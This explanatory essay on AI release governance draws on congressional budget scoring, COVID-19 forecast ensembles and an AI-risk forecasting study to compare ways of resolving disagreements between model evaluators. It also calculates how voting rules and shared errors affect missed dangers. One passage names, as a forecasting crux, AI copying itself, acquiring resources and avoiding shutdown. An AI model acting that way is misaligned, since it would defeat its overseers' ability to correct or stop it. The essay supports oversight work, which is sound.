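When estimates disagree, somebody still has to decide whether to hold a model back, even if officials publish every estimate. The estimators can negotiate an agreed figure, as Michigan's do, or record their dissents, as American intelligence agencies do. A law can also name which estimate counts, or a formula can combine them all. Or the estimators can explain in public why they differ and leave the decision to others.

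### Naming the estimate that counts

Congress mostly uses cost estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to enforce its budget rules. When a bill seems to break a limit on spending or deficits, any senator can object, and the bill's supporters then usually need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to continue. To decide whether the bill breaks the limit, the Senate normally uses CBO's figure, even if a university has a better forecast. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation supply most of the tax estimates.

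After a bill becomes law, the official estimate of its effect on the deficit comes from OMB, the president's budget office, rather than CBO. The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 requires automatic spending cuts if new laws add to deficits over five or ten years. CBO (2025) published its own figure for the 2025 tax law, but explained that OMB's estimate goes on the official scorecards. Congress has repeatedly passed laws to stop the cuts.

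A Supreme Court decision helps explain this split. A 1985 law let the head of GAO determine the size of automatic cuts. The court struck that power down in 1986, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, because Congress can remove GAO's head and so can't give that official the job of carrying out a law. An AI office that worked for Congress would probably face the same limit. It could publish an estimate that embarrassed the administration, but an executive agency would have to make any estimate that automatically blocked a model's release.

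### The Senate's two baselines

In 2025 Republican senators wanted to pass President Trump's tax and spending bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some budget bills with a simple majority. Under the procedure's limits, the Finance Committee's part of the bill could add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years and nothing after that.

To measure a bill's cost, CBO compares it with a baseline, a projection of what would happen without the bill. By law, CBO's baseline assumes that most tax cuts expire on schedule. Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, so extending them would cost trillions of dollars. Senator Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, set a different baseline that assumed the tax cuts would continue anyway, so extending them cost nothing by that measure.

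CBO scored the bill both ways. The table uses figures from CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) and the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | CBO's usual baseline | The Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
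| Finance Committee's part, Senate version | adds nearly $3.5 trillion | saves $0.3 trillion |
| Whole bill, Senate version | adds nearly $3.3 trillion | saves $0.5 trillion |
| Law as enacted | adds $3.4 trillion | saves $0.4 trillion |
| Does the Finance part add to deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

The bill therefore broke both limits under one baseline and neither under the other. Senators disagreed about which baseline to compare it with. The dispute had little to do with how people would respond to lower taxes, because CBO's analysts produced both sets of scores.

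Graham relied on a section of the 1974 budget act under which the Budget Committee's estimates determine whether a bill meets the limits. The Senate upheld his decision 53 to 47 on June 30. CBO's figures had carried authority partly because the committee usually used them.

There is a fair argument for Graham's baseline. CBO's usual baseline treats taxes and spending differently, since it assumes that most large benefit programmes will continue after their legal authority expires but does not assume the same of tax cuts. Russell Vought, OMB's director, accused fiscal watchdogs of misleading the public by not assuming that current tax policy would continue, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

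But the Senate's baseline creates a loophole. Suppose Congress passes a three-year tax cut that costs $100 billion a year, for a recorded cost of $300 billion. When the tax cut is about to expire, Congress switches to a baseline that assumes it will continue, and extends it for seven more years at no recorded cost. Over the ten years, the government loses $1 trillion in revenue, but the official scores add up to $300 billion.

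The 2025 tax law contains new temporary tax breaks, including ones for tips and overtime pay. In its score, the Senate treated the old temporary cuts as permanent and the new ones as temporary. House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) made the partisan but reasonable complaint that this was "internally inconsistent".

The same problem could arise in AI if a law named the office whose score counts but didn't specify the test conditions. Suppose the law restricted any model that scored above 50% on an official hacking test, and a model scored 70% with its safeguards off and 20% with them on. Both scores would be accurate, and whoever chose the conditions would decide whether the law applied, so the law would have to specify them too. CAISI and GAO have already made different choices about safeguards in their own tests.

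### Averaging forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Another approach is to combine the estimates with a formula. In April 2020 a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. University groups, companies and individuals submitted forecasts of how many deaths each state would report over the next four weeks, with uncertainty ranges. The hub's staff combined these into a single "ensemble" forecast, which for most of the period was the median. The CDC used the ensemble in its public statements.

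*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the ensemble over 79 weeks with 26 submitted models and a simple baseline, which predicted that next week's deaths would match last week's. The paper's measure of error penalises forecasts whose range is very wide or misses the true number.

The ensemble was the most accurate, with 39% less error than the baseline. The two best individual models had 37% and 36% less. Nine of the submitted models did no better than the baseline, and the worst had more than three times its error.

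The ensemble improved on the best model by only about 3%, but nobody knew in April 2020 which model would turn out best, and the leader changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next. The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was dependable. It ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and was the only forecast that beat the baseline in every state and territory.

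The ensemble did worse when the models shared a mistake. Most of them predicted too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking, so their median did too. In the ensemble's worst week, in early December 2020, 15 of the other 26 models made better four-week forecasts. Its 95% ranges contained the true number of deaths 90% of the time, close to the intended 95%, but less than 80% of the time during some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, when hospitals most needed a reliable forecast.

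A formula can also give more weight to forecasters with better records. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) tried both equal weights and weights based on past performance. They had 22 models covering 49 states, and each forecast could soon be checked against what happened. An AI office that makes a few risk estimates a year would take decades to build a comparable record.

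The median is still useful when estimators have no track record, because it discourages exaggeration. In the earlier example, three offices put the chance of a major attack at 2%, 5% and 20%. If the third office raises its figure to 60% to alarm ministers, the average goes from 9% to 22%, but the median stays at 5%. The median would also stay at 5% if the third office raised its figure because of real evidence that the others hadn't read.

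### Publishing the reasons for a difference

Estimators can also keep their own figures and explain why they differ, as CBO regularly does. In a review of its transparency efforts, CBO (2026) lists several reasons why its economic forecasts might differ from those of other forecasters. The others may have had different data or used different models, and some assume that Congress will change the law, while CBO assumes it won't.

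The best explanations of why two estimates differ include facts that readers can check. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Navy's shipbuilding plan to cost more than the Navy estimates, mostly because some ships have taken longer and been harder to build than the Navy anticipated, and because some of the Navy's estimates leave out changes in the shipbuilding industry that have raised costs. A member of Congress can look up how late the last few ships were and decide which estimate to believe.

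The White House also compares its economic forecast with others. In the assumptions for its 2027 budget, the White House (2026) forecast growth of 3.5% for 2026, compared with 2.2% from CBO and 1.8% from the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters. It explained that its forecast assumes the president's policies, including deregulation and more energy production, will take effect, and that the forecasts were made in different months.

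These explanations are useful, but the gap remains. The White House expects growth to average 3% a year until 2036, over a percentage point more than CBO does. It calculates that growth one point lower throughout that period would add about $4.3 trillion to deficits. The private forecasters could assume that the president's policies would take effect, yet they expected growth of only about 1.9% a year, close to CBO's forecast. So the difference in assumptions probably explains only part of the gap, and the rest comes from the White House's belief that the policies will work unusually well.

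One year's growth won't settle the disagreement between CBO and the White House. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, a range that includes the White House's figure. If both forecasts have normally distributed errors of that size, growth of exactly 2.2%, the middle of that range, would be only about 1.3 times as likely under CBO's forecast as under the White House's.

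Reconciliation also requires a second estimate. CBO notes that it can rarely compare its cost estimates for bills with anyone else's, because few other organisations estimate federal costs. The same problem arises with unreleased AI models, which few estimators can test.

### When AI forecasters tried to agree

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) explored how far structured argument can narrow disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and the typical sceptic put in 80 hours.

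The concerned group and the sceptics forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small movement had other causes, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk.

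Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

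The study was small, and its concerned participants were recruited through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, so they may not represent concerned experts in general. Still, it suggests a government shouldn't wait for its estimators to agree about the largest risks. The study's eight weeks of argument were also longer than the 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 allows.

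The argument did show where the forecasters disagreed. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, the two groups' medians were 40% and 30%. So they disagreed partly about timing and partly about whether AI would kill nearly everyone or cause other severe harm.

People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1%, then estimates of 0.12% and 20% both justify it. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. The two groups would disagree about a more expensive precaution that was worth taking only above 1%.

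### Three evaluators and one release

A release decision is usually yes or no. Suppose three independent evaluators test each new model, and each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The government must decide in advance how many flags will block a release.

If any one flag is enough, a dangerous model gets through only when all three evaluators miss it, which happens $0.2^3$ of the time, or 0.8%. If a majority must flag it, it gets through when at least two miss it:

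$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=10.4\%$$

The last two columns of the table apply the percentages to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Rule for blocking | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked | Missed, of 100 | Blocked, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 20% | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| Any one of three flags it | 0.8% | 27.1% | 1 | 244 |
| At least two flag it | 10.4% | 2.8% | 10 | 25 |
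| All three flag it | 48.8% | 0.1% | 49 | 1 |

Majority voting is better than a single evaluator on both counts, which neither rule for two offices could achieve.

Whether the government should go further and let one flag block a release depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with majority voting, that rule stops about 10 more dangerous models and blocks about 219 more safe ones. It is justified only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 23 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the figure rises to about 250. Requiring all three flags makes sense only if blocking a safe model does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as releasing a dangerous one, which is hard to imagine for a model that might help someone attack a hospital.

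The harm from missing a danger or delaying a release varies a lot from case to case. Missing a danger is much worse for a downloadable model, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it, whereas a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. Delay also does harm beyond lost sales. The organisations that received Mythos Preview used it to find and repair flaws in their software, and each week without such a model leaves those flaws open.

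A short delay does less harm than a long one, so a government could reasonably require fewer flags for it. For example, it might hold a model back for two weeks if one estimator flags it, but require a flag from a second estimator for anything longer.

Evaluators could spend those two weeks checking the warning. If one evaluator reports that a model broke into a hardened network, the others can read the record and repeat the attack. Suppose this check removes 80% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real warnings. The one-flag rule would then miss 5.8% of dangerous models, about half as many as majority voting, and block 5.4% of safe ones, about twice as many. A warning based on judgement, such as a belief that criminals will soon learn to use the model, would be much harder to check in two weeks.

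### When the evaluators share mistakes

The table assumes that the evaluators' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that half the time they all make the same judgement, right or wrong, because they use the same software or leave out the same tool, and that the other half of the time their errors are independent. Any two evaluators' errors then have a correlation of 0.5.

| Rule for blocking | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
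|---|---|---|
| Any one of three flags it | 10.4%, up from 0.8% | 18.6%, down from 27.1% |
| At least two flag it | 15.2%, up from 10.4% | 6.4%, up from 2.8% |
| All three flag it | 34.4%, down from 48.8% | 5.1%, up from 0.1% |

Shared mistakes weaken the one-flag rule most. Under that rule, a government that believed it was missing fewer than one dangerous model in a hundred would be missing about one in ten. As the evaluators share more of their mistakes, the error rates of all three rules approach those of a single evaluator. The same effect limits the gain from averaging budget forecasts.

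Shared mistakes don't change which rule is best in this example, but they make the choice matter less. Compared with majority voting, the one-flag rule now stops half as many extra dangerous models as before and blocks half as many extra safe ones, so the break-even point is still about 23 to 1. Once the evaluators have much in common, a government would gain more by giving one of them different tools and tests than by debating how many flags to require.

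The evaluators might also change their behaviour in response to the rule. An evaluator who knows that a single flag will block a release may hesitate to raise one, especially if the developer can refuse access next time. Under majority voting, each evaluator may leave the hard work to the other two. The error rates would then be worse than the government assumed when it picked the rule.

### Whether politicians will pick the convenient estimate anyway

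Without a fixed rule for settling disagreements, politicians could use whichever estimate they like. In the three-evaluator example with unrelated errors, the evaluators disagree on 48% of dangerous models and 27% of safe ones. An official who could choose the rule after seeing the results could justify either decision in all of those cases. For example, the official could require all three evaluators to flag a favoured company's model before acting against it, but act against a rival's model on a single flag. A government can prevent this only by choosing the rule, the test conditions and the threshold before the evaluators begin.

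The Senate's conduct in 2025 is good evidence that the objection holds even when there is a rule. The limits had been in place for months, and the majority avoided them by changing the baseline days before the final vote.

But the limit on later deficits had constrained the same party eight years earlier. In 2017 Republicans also used reconciliation, and they gave most of their tax cuts for individuals an end date, largely because permanent cuts would have added to deficits after the tenth year. As a result, the cuts were expiring in 2025 and the party needed another bill to extend them.

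Senators also had to change the baseline in public. They voted on it, and CBO published the unfavourable score within a day of the favourable one. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, led with the $3.4 trillion figure and called the other method "novel". This didn't stop the bill, but voters who cared about deficits could find out what it would cost under the usual method.

The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so an American administration could raise it the week before a favoured company submitted a model, and nobody outside the government would know. Congress could require the NSA to send its threshold and test conditions to the intelligence committees before testing begins, and to report any later change along with the name of the official who ordered it.

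Officials should still be able to override the rule, because an estimate of danger doesn't cover considerations such as whether defenders urgently need a model during an attack. But they would have to say that they were releasing the model despite the warning, and could no longer avoid the warning by picking a different test.
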